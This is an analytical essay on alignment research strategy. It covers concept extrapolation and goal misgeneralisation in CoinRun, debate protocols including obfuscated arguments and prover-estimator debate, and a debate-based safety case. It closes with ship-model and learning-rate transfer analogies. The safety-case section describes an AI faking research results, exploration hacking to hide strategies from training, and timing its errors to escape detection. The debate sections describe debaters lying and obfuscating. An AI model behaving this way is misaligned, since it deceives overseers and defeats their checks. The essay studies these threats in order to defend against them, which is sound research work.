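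In the digit task, if all four kinds of image are equally common, the only two rules in the table with unrelated answers are "read the top digit" and "read the bottom digit". The penalty therefore favours the pair that people would choose. It works less well when the features usually agree. At a mix rate of 10 per cent in HappyFaces, a perfect text classifier and a perfect expression classifier give the same answer on 90 per cent of the unlabelled photographs. If happy and sad faces are equally common, the two classifiers' mutual information is about 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two yes-or-no classifiers. DivDis therefore penalises the correct pair heavily, whereas Aligned AI designed one version of its method for low mix rates.

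Aligned AI also recreated an old, probably untrue story about a military network that learnt to detect the weather instead of tanks. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones. It separated the training images perfectly by brightness, then failed on more varied images. Using unlabelled images, the company's algorithm found a second candidate classifier that did detect tanks. Leask and colleagues showed rows of example photographs but gave no accuracy figures. A reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that the details would appear in a forthcoming paper.

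### An agent that runs past the coin

An image classifier takes no actions, so it cannot show whether a system will pursue the goal chosen for it. CoinRun, the video game Li and colleagues used as an illustration, provides a simple test. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents tended to miss it and continue to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from an ordinary loss of ability, such as playing badly because the picture's contrast has changed.

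The definition uses an intended reward function, R, which rewards getting the coin, and a proxy, R′, which rewards reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, the same behaviour maximises both. An agent has misgeneralised if it still acts as if maximising R′ on new levels where maximising R would require different behaviour.

Another research group confirmed the failure and found a simple remedy in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Agents trained with the coin at random positions in the rightmost fifth of the level learnt to seek it anywhere. This remedy works when developers know which feature to vary. Armstrong wanted a method that did not require them to foresee the problem, and he had told Filan that he thought the image techniques would also work on CoinRun.

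Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported testing their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), in the game *CoinRun*. ACE first learnt which situations brought rewards on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no rewards, and recorded its observations from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing these with data from the ordinary levels, it produced two candidate reward functions, one matching "go to the right" and the other "get the coin".

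The agent could then show a person a picture of success under each candidate and ask which was correct. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward. A "prudent" version asked nobody and maximised the average of the two candidates. If reaching the end and getting the coin each give a reward of 1, doing only one gives an average of 0.5 and doing both gives 1. The prudent agent therefore had a reason to get the coin even though it did not know that this was the real goal.

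Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right gets the coin on more than half the levels because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues therefore measured improvement over that baseline, and found that the standard agent improved on it by 3.6 percentage points and the best ACE agent by 16.2. When the coin was visible behind the agent at the right-hand wall, the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

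This is good evidence that the second agent had a different goal, but the paper's claim to have solved the challenge is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin on 28 per cent of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how often an agent rewarded for real coins on such levels would get them, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the agent's goal and how much to clumsy play. The ACE agent also practised on the new kind of level and the standard agent did not, which may account for some of the difference between them.

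Independent researchers have confirmed the failure, but they cannot confirm that ACE fixes it, because Armstrong and colleagues call ACE a proprietary algorithm and their paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it forms the candidates. Their scores are also hard to compare with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, although one member of Langosco's team told Armstrong's team that its scoring was reasonable.

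### What Armstrong believed but had not proved

In these experiments, a person chose between the candidates. Armstrong told Filan that this was a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than people. He expected that getting the right extrapolation among the candidates would be harder than choosing it. If an AI were hesitating between making videos of happy people and making people happy, he said, most of the problem would already be solved.

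He had a reason to hope the right candidate would appear. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people, with high rewards, and videos of sad people, with low ones. The hypothesis that best fits its training is that the videos themselves matter, and an AI that adopted it might fill the universe with videos of happy people. But an AI with a good world model also knows that the videos show real people whose moods have causes in their bodies and lives. "Make those people happy" should therefore be a fairly simple hypothesis, much simpler than one linking the rewards to share prices or the moons of Jupiter.

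This is an answer to the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a symbol comes to refer to something in the world. Armstrong called it his "strong belief" and said he had not proved it. The image experiments support it only a little. In HappyFaces, both candidates were visible in the picture, whereas real happiness is not in the video. An AI would have to infer it and then prefer it to a simpler explanation that fits the rewards better.

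Armstrong also suggested that an AI might not have to choose, because it could act conservatively across several candidates, as the prudent agent later did. Filan asked what would happen if the candidates were opposites. For example, under one candidate his bank balance should always be high, and under another it should be high until the Bitcoin blockchain (the growing public record of Bitcoin transactions) reaches a certain length, and low after that. Beyond that length, the average of the two is zero, so the AI would have no preference.

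Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless a person's behaviour or stated wishes pointed to them, just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse next Tuesday. People's other values do not reverse like this, and people would say they do not want them to. Filan kept asking how a programmer would write this down. Armstrong proposed scoring candidates on several criteria, including simplicity, but accepted that "conservative combination" was a placeholder for a method he did not yet have. He also hoped to find a formula that identifies wireheading without referring to human values, and put the chance that one exists at 40 per cent.

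### Soares's criticism

In July 2022, two months before the podcast came out, Soares published an essay arguing that most alignment research avoids the central difficulty, which he calls the "sharp left turn". This is when an AI's capabilities begin to work far outside its training but its alignment does not. He counted concept extrapolation among research that might make AI slightly safer but mostly would not help with this difficulty.

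Soares objected that Aligned AI's concrete work amounted to getting classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous images. He thought this was worth doing, and said that leaving it out would be embarrassing. But he argued that it helps only once developers can get a powerful AI to pursue a concept of their choice, and he did not see how it would bring them closer to that. Rob Bensinger, whose comments Soares endorsed, said that safe classifiers and safe AGI pose different engineering problems, as bridges and lifts do. He also worried that people would hear that image classifiers were now "aligned" and think the original problem was nearly solved.

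Soares included replies from Armstrong and from Rebecca Gorman, a colleague at Aligned AI. Armstrong explained how the benchmark represents the larger problem. The labelled photographs stand for the AI's familiar environment, the unlabelled ones for its improved world model, and the two classifiers for the goals it might now have. He wrote that after many years of work, he no longer expected philosophy, mathematics or modelling to provide the key insights, at least for the time being, and that these would have to come from experiments. Gorman agreed that aligning an AGI is not just a larger version of making narrow systems robust, but said that some of the methods might generalise, which she called a hopeful statement.

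These replies explain why the group chose its toy model, but they do not address the part of the problem Soares thought was missing. In HappyFaces, the developers supply the new images and a person picks the classifier. CoinRun goes further in that the agent then pursues the chosen goal. It does so because its developers could stop it, ask a question and retrain it, which an AI undergoing a sharp left turn might not allow.

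Soares's objection also has a weakness. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, whose work Soares had criticised in the same essay, complained that Soares had not described the sharp left turn concretely enough to check whether a method would still work after it. If that criticism is right, no experiment on image classifiers could satisfy him, and his verdict on concept extrapolation depends largely on an intuition about where the difficulty lies.

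### Value generalisation

Armstrong returned to the subject in a series of posts in 2026, seeking advice, criticism and funding for a new research programme. He now calls the central ability "value generalisation", meaning an AI's ability to correctly extend human values to situations that neither it nor people have seen before.

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of generalisation. Suppose a classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves stand on snow. With naive generalisation, it applies whatever rule it learnt and labels any animal on a pale background a wolf. With guided generalisation, people keep correcting its mistakes. With explicit generalisation, the system would recognise that a photograph differs from its training data in a way that matters, work out which features are relevant, and decide accordingly, asking a person if necessary. Armstrong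 argues that alignment needs explicit generalisation, and that larger models and more corrections will not reliably produce it.

In his view, values are harder to generalise than facts because an AI can test its factual beliefs against the world. It can also drop a scientific concept that is no longer useful, as biologists dropped the idea of a vital force, but it must not drop "suffering" from an instruction to prevent human suffering, however awkward the concept becomes in its new model.

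Armstrong believes that current language models lack this ability. He asked Claude Fable 5 about a story in which a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and objects that this fellow, who is small, pale and a bit stupid, is not a real human. Claude recognized the resemblance to the tale of Diogenes, who answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by producing a plucked chicken, but missed the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading but says that was the point. However, many people would also assume that a fellow is a person, and one trick question is weak evidence about language models in general.

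A reader asked how anyone would verify that such an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered, "By construction and by design." He wrote that with a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that implements it, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. Practical theory building requires this inference, but Armstrong assumes here that the theory already exists. A proof would also need a definition of generalising well, and Armstrong argues elsewhere in the series that nobody can define human values rigorously across all possible futures.

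Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, also accepts that the research would make AI more capable. To extend "happiness" beyond smiles, an AI has to learn how smiles, hormones and people's reports of their feelings are related, and how someone could fake each of them. This knowledge is useful whatever the AI's goal. An algorithm that can carry a human value over to a new world model could do the same for any other goal. Armstrong intends to look for a way to separate the two, but is not optimistic.

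He would still go ahead, and soon, because he thinks alignment requires explicit generalisation, even though AIs could become very powerful without it. He argues that somebody will therefore have to develop it at some point, and that it is safer to do this while models are weak enough to control. If other methods of alignment turn out to be good enough, this argument fails and the programme would have increased the danger for no benefit.

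Because of the risk, Armstrong favours a company that can keep its methods secret over an open research institute. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He concedes that the board would have little power if employees were willing to take their knowledge to another firm.

### The programme by its own standard

Armstrong and Filan agreed on a sequence whose first step is to turn a proto-theory into a theory, and the work on images and CoinRun completed part of that step. It showed that ordinary training methods can produce several candidate goals from unlabelled data, and Armstrong correctly predicted that the approach would carry over from classifiers to a simple agent.

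This work has not produced a theory. Armstrong has not published the conditions under which the right candidate will appear, or predicted a case in which ACE will fail. When Filan asked whether the work on faces would reveal much about extending a concept like legal equality, Armstrong said that if he already knew, "we would have a decent theory for how to go about it". Four years later, he still calls grouping these problems under one heading a judgement call. He proposes to test that judgement by attempting the programme and seeing whether it succeeds quickly or splits into unrelated problems.

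Secrecy makes the standard harder to meet. A developer who relied on direct transfer could at least test a secret algorithm on new tasks, but someone who relies on a theory needs to examine its assumptions, which outsiders cannot do for ACE. Armstrong acknowledges that openness brings scrutiny and trust, but thinks the danger of the research outweighs these benefits.

The group has also not always kept to its own distinction. Armstrong and colleagues end the CoinRun paper by suggesting that ACE, because it does not depend on a particular type of model, "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation". They offer no theory of why it would, only evidence that it worked in one video game. Armstrong had told Filan that he would not make this kind of argument about images.

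## Debate: from small experiments to a theorem and a safety case

Researchers working on debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, have gone further than Armstrong's group in turning experiments into theory. Through small experiments, they found an unrealistic assumption in their original theory. They then revised the theory, proved a theorem about the new version and sketched a safety case that relies on it.

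### Practising with stand-ins

In 2021, Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, wanted to run useful experiments without knowing how anyone would build an AGI. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris preferred to start from a technique rather than from a task that an AGI should do or a way it might fail. When part of a promising technique needs abilities that no model has yet, researchers replace that part with people, hand-written programs or weaker models, and simplify the task until it is feasible. If the simplified version works, they have practised something they will need later, and if not, they have found a difficulty that better models may not remove.

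Redwood chose adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, an overseer judges the results, and developers train the model on its failures. Redwood's staff played the adversary and paid labellers played the overseer. The task was to continue a story without describing an injury. A language model proposed continuations, and a classifier rejected any it flagged as describing an injury.

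In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood reported that adversarial training had roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that helped them search and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But the team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. They later wrote that they had fallen well short of this and that their first announcement had been too positive.

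Someone relying on direct transfer would count this as a weak result for adversarial training. Redwood also learned how hard the technique is to carry out. Work of this kind builds familiarity and skill, but it does not produce the argument practical theory building needs, that the technique will be safe on a powerful system.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) looked for a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, but they can recognise a good one. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, the first could dispute the criticism, and so on.

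In the basic protocol, two systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. For example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or weather. If both debaters are good, each will have picked its strongest arguments.

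The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as a question for experiment, but they also gave a theoretical reason to expect it. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. No person could count them. The system must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to divide next. After about 30 halvings, one number is left, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

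Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replaced the human with a judge that can run only polynomial-time computations, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play, debate lets such a judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

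### Reading a digit from six pixels

Systems in 2018 could not hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. This information advantage stood in for greater intelligence.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels containing ink. An honest player argued for the true digit and a liar for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels and could not misreport them. The image counted as a win for honesty only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies.

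| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change its story | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar choose a digit in advance helped the honest player a great deal. This fits the theory, because a fixed claim leaves fewer lines of argument for a short debate to cover. In most of the lies that still worked, the liar claimed that another digit was an 8 or 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest player could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

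A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose the moves. It tested thousands of continuations on the judge itself, which gave it the judge's exact reactions. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate needed extensive testing, and did not infer from the digit experiment that it would work with people. They worried that a human judge might favour whatever he or she already believed.

### What human debaters discovered

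In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts (*Writeup*). Like Redwood, they used people as stand-ins, in this case for the debaters as well as the judge. Many of the questions were physics problems.

Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided saying anything precise, so the new rules specified which claim was under discussion. Others used an ambiguous term and chose its meaning later, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, which penalises a debater for inconsistent answers.

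By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found a trick they could not stop, which they called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could defend a false answer with a long argument in which nearly every step was correct. Both debaters knew the argument had a flaw somewhere, but neither could find it.

Barnes illustrated it with the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that this number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and much of modern encryption relies on this being infeasible. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

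In the prime-counting debate, the opponent always knew which half was wrong because it had unlimited computing power. The trials showed how much depended on that assumption. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw. An opponent that knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it in ten halvings, but one that has to guess will find it in only about one debate in 1,024. In the rest, the judge sees a correct step and rewards the liar. Guessing works only for short arguments, or for arguments that remain sound unless many steps are wrong.

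Theorists already knew that a debater with limited computing power might face an impossible search. They learnt from the trials that people could create this situation in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question in the study. The trials did not measure how often AI debaters would do this, but they showed that any theory of debate would have to account for limits on what the debaters can compute.

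### Restoring the short debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. To achieve this, they no longer had the debate narrow from claim to subclaim, so the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece of code works.

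That may be impossible in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument short enough for one AI to give another can be far too long to write out for a person. A debate that explores only part of the longer version would avoid this problem, but it would also make obfuscated arguments possible again.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces the next protocol, prover-estimator debate, which gives the two systems different jobs. The prover answers a question. The estimator puts a probability on the answer being correct and does not have to find a flaw in it.

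The prover next labels that probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims only after the prover has done this. The prover gains or loses points depending on how well its label matches the result these new probabilities imply. It then chooses a subclaim to break down further, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

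Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. To simplify, suppose a person then checks whichever subclaim the prover picks. If the prover bets that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

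The prover does no better by betting that 90 per cent is too high, so obfuscation doesn't help it. It could gain if it were able to identify which subclaim was false, but the estimator can use the same abilities and should then be able to do so too.

Code reviewers do something similar when they suspect a program has bugs but cannot find them. They can ask for more tests and withhold approval until the tests provide enough evidence.

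### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times the prover breaks a claim down, and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is no more sensitive than ρ allows, then on nearly all questions an honest prover can earn an average of at least

1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹

however powerful or dishonest the estimator is. The other half concerns a prover that may lie. For every strategy the prover could use, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps its average payoff to at most

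P ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η (eta) is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. If ρ is 2 and d is 3, an honest prover can earn at least 0.0625. A prover that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly earns at most 0.05 plus the margin, so it would do better to be honest if the margin is small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that, at an equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if the assumptions fail rarely enough. At such an equilibrium, the estimator plays nearly its best response to the prover, and the prover has chosen nearly the best strategy given that response. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy, ε has to be 1 per cent. If ρ is 2 and d is 3, each of the two main assumptions can then fail on at most one question in 1,600.

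The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists by describing a procedure that would construct it, but nobody could run the procedure because each step requires the true answers. Their bound on the estimator's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, increasing by a factor of about 84 million when each round goes from two subclaims to ten.

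### Arguments that can survive small errors

The number ρ comes from the stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong as a result. This must hold even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination.

Suppose the claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Errors in a quarter of the supporting studies would overturn the majority. If each of those studies has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, the errors could be arranged so that the majority always disappears, which makes ρ 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, so a 1 per cent doubt about each subclaim could become a 10 per cent doubt about the conclusion.

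Stability prevents a dishonest estimator from hiding a large error by splitting it into many small ones. If ρ is 4 and the estimator is 40 points off about the main claim, it must be at least 10 points off about some subclaim to keep its numbers consistent. The stakes are four times higher in the next round, so a 10-point error there is penalized as heavily as a 40-point error about the main claim.

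Less stable arguments also make training slower. Developers need roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. With three levels (d = 3), that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10.

If an argument is too unstable, the prover loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness but not of safety, because an estimator can still defeat false arguments. The protocol therefore only partly solves the problem from the human trials. Barnes and Christiano could not distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and prover-estimator debate cannot either when the arguments are unstable, so it rejects both. One suggestion for future work is to have a computer check mathematical subclaims, which usually depend on every step being correct, and to keep debate for questions where many pieces of uncertain evidence support the answer.

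The first version of the theorem, released in June 2025, was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of one subclaim given others instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026. They could do this because the proof, unlike Armstrong's algorithm, was public. A developer who had deployed a system in 2025 because of the theorem would have relied on a mistake that testing the system was unlikely to reveal.

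### A safety case with gaps

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need to show. It was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, shortly before the first version of the theorem came out. The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and produces a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy advises staff but cannot run code, and would need its own similar safety case.

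The argument has four main claims. Most of the evidence is hypothetical, so "experiment" in this table usually means one that a developer would still have to run.

| Main claim | What the developer must show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI has learnt to play the debate game well | Efficient debaters that reach equilibrium exist | Theory (proof) |
| | Training has settled down | Experiment |
| | Training can find the right equilibrium | Theory, for simpler games only |
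| | Exploration hacking is the main thing that could prevent this | Neither (a hunch) |
| | The AI is not exploration hacking | Neither (no reliable method yet) |
| 2. An AI that plays well is mostly correct | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument | Theory (proof) |
| | Examining every argument leads to the truth | Theory (informal) |
| | Human judges make few systematic errors | Experiment |
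| | The model that imitates the judges is accurate | Experiment |
| | Small errors do not change the answer | Neither (no evidence yet) |
| 3. It stays mostly correct in use | Continued training corrects any drift | Theory, plus checks of the set-up |
| 4. The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the AI can get away with | Neither (expert judgement and a calculation) |

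Exploration hacking, mentioned in the first claim, is when a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument because it does not want people to know about it. Training would then appear to have converged even though better play was possible. One proposed check is to train the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable method for addressing it a major gap.

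For the second claim, they compare debate with a computation too large to run, in which a judge would examine every possible line of argument and counterargument. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, but not that those answers are true, which depends partly on the judges. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but a bias that most people share would not.

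An argument that uses one word in two senses could mislead even unbiased judges. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination, which came out of the human trials, deals with this problem. Prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol, addresses a different trick that human debaters discovered, but it is exposed to this one again because it does not include cross-examination.

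The third claim relies on continuing the debates while the AI works. They cover its answers and its individual actions, and the developer regularly retrains the AI on the results.

The fourth claim needs a calculation. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the AI gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors were random, the chance of ten or more in one run would be about one in nine million. But an AI that could choose when to misbehave might concentrate its errors in one run. Over 1,000 runs, the same error rate would allow 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill an entire run. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining and on resetting the datacentre to prevent this, and admit that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

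They also suggest debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. Like the panel of mushroom classifiers, this helps little if all the debates share a blind spot.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that, overall, the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only settings where a few mistakes do little harm. Where one mistake could be disastrous, as in Yudkowsky's first critical try, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining after the mistake would come too late. They hope that an AI in a low-stakes setting could help with the research that the dangerous cases require.

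### What the theory says to measure

The human trials changed the theory of debate, and the revised theory gives experimenters more specific things to measure, though few of the early experiments measured them. Buhl and colleagues' review, from early 2025, found some evidence that debate helps judges when the debaters have information that the judges lack, as in the digit game. This benefit had not carried over to experiments with little or no difference in information. Most studies had also used the same set of reading-comprehension questions, and their debates hardly broke claims down. Such debates give little opportunity for obfuscation, so they cannot show whether it is a serious problem for AI debaters.

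*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies the judges and reaches the conclusion in its title. Its debate prompts fix the facts, evidence and conclusion of each turn and separately specify the style of reasoning that connects them, so the design can separate the effect of presentation from the effect of evidence. If the judges are biased, no theorem about the debaters can establish the second claim of the safety case.

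*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the concern that a debater can follow the rules and say only true things, yet disclose information that people did not want it to reveal. An experiment that scored only the accuracy of the answers would not detect these disclosures.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several changes to debate experiments. One system, the prover, should propose and defend an answer, while the other, the estimator, looks for weaknesses and states explicit probabilities. Developers should update the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against a nearly optimal opponent. If the estimator is that good, the prover's average payoff shows whether training has worked, because the theorem gives the minimum average payoff for an honest prover with a stable argument.

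The most important thing to measure is stability. Researchers could collect arguments from real AI research, slightly change the probabilities of the subclaims, and record how much the conclusions change. If most conclusions barely change, the theorem applies to the research the safety case is about. If they often reverse, prover-estimator debate could still reject false answers, but it would reject too many true ones to be much help.

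## When a theory can justify transfer

Armstrong told Filan that his group would deploy only on the basis of a "sufficiently solid" framework, but he didn't say what would make a framework solid. The debate researchers have a theorem and a list of things to measure, but they still have to decide when the measurements are good enough. People in some other fields have long used theory to justify acting on small-scale results, and their record suggests what to require of a theory.

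### Towing a model ship

In the 1860s, naval architects could not reliably predict how much power a new hull would need. They could tow a small model and measure the pull, but nobody knew how to use the result to predict the pull needed for a full-sized ship. John Scott Russell, a leading shipbuilder, told the engineer William Froude that he would enjoy such experiments but that they would have little practical use.

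Froude made them useful by splitting the resistance in two. A moving hull spends energy on making waves and on friction with the water. In deep water, a wave of length w travels at a speed of √(gw/2π), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The waves that keep pace with a ship moving at speed V therefore have a length of 2πV²/g. It follows that two hulls of the same shape, with lengths L, make the same pattern of waves relative to their size whenever they have the same value of

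V ÷ √(gL)

If a 100-metre ship is to travel at 10 metres a second, a 1/25 model of it has to move at 2 metres a second, because the speed is divided by the square root of 25. The ship's waves are then about 64 metres long and the model's about 2.6 metres, which in both cases is 0.64 of the hull's length. The ship's waves are also 25 times as high, so they cause pressures 25 times as great, over an area 625 times as large. In water of the same density, the ship's wave resistance is therefore 25³, or 15,625, times the model's.

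Friction instead depends on speed multiplied by length, divided by a measure of the water's viscosity. Matching that quantity would require towing the model at 250 metres a second rather than 2. Since no test can match both quantities, Froude calculated the friction separately, using a formula he had fitted to measurements on planks up to 50 feet long.

Suppose the pull on the model is 32 newtons, and 20 of them are due to friction, according to the formula. The other 12 come from waves, and the theory justifies multiplying only these by 15,625, which gives 187,500 newtons for the ship. If the formula gives 155,000 newtons for the ship's own friction, the total is 342,500. Multiplying all 32 newtons by 15,625 would have given 500,000, which is 46 per cent too high.

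In the early 1870s, the navy let Froude check his method by towing a warship, HMS *Greyhound*. Its resistance closely followed the curve he had predicted from a model but was somewhat higher. After seeing the result, he attributed the difference to the rough copper on the ship's hull. Naval architects still add an allowance, based on experience with real ships, for what their calculations miss.

Froude's law also leaves out effects that matter only at higher speeds. In 1894, Charles Parsons's steam yacht *Turbinia* went much more slowly than he had hoped, because its propellers turned so fast that pockets of vapour formed around them. This effect depends on air pressure, which does not shrink with the model in an open tank, so an ordinary towing test could have matched Froude's ratio without revealing the problem.

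### Copying a learning rate

Machine learning has its own scaling theory for the learning rate, which controls how far the training algorithm moves a network's weights at each step. If the rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the network learns slowly. Trying many rates on the largest models is too expensive, so *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposed finding the best rate on a small network and copying it to a large one.

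In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate does not transfer across widths. When Yang and colleagues widened an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best rate shifted roughly tenfold. It shifts because random weights and learnt changes add up differently as the network widens. Each unit sums signals from all the units in the layer before it. At the start of training the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the width. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the inputs, so the changes reinforce one another and their sum grows in proportion to the width.

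Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple network that has n units and turns an input x into

(U₁V₁ + U₂V₂ + … + UₙVₙ) × x

In the usual set-up, each U starts at a size of about 1 and each V at about 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to each V, where θ depends on the network's error. The bracket then contains θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²), which is roughly θn. This term is 32 times larger at a width of 8,192 than at 256, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is far too high for the wide one.

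The alternative, the "maximal update parametrisation" (μP), starts each V at about 1/n, divides the learning rate for the Vs by n and multiplies the rate for the Us by n. The troublesome term becomes θ(U₁² + … + Uₙ²)/n, which is about θ at any width, and the corresponding term for the Us also stays near θ. Similar rules for each type of layer keep the effect of a training step about the same regardless of the network's width. As the width grows, training approaches a limit, and the best learning rate should too.

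In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues searched for good settings on a model with about 40 million weights and copied them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, 168 times as many. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The large model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size on most tests and was comparable to one twice as large.

They reported flaws in the comparison. When they retrained the original model as a baseline, they mistakenly gave it a different form of attention (the part of the network that relates words to one another). They also had to train their own model with more precise arithmetic because it kept becoming unstable.

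Their smaller experiments compare direct transfer with theory-guided transfer more cleanly. On two translation tasks and two sizes of the language model BERT, they copied settings from a small model both with and without the μP rules. Training broke down every time they left the rules out. When they applied the rules, the larger BERT reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Both methods drew on results from small models, but only the theory included a way to convert those results for larger ones.

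### Where the learning-rate theory breaks

Yang and colleagues had theoretical grounds for transfer across widths. They had only experimental evidence for transfer across depth (the number of layers), batch size and length of training. They did not expect any transfer of settings that prevent overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples too closely.

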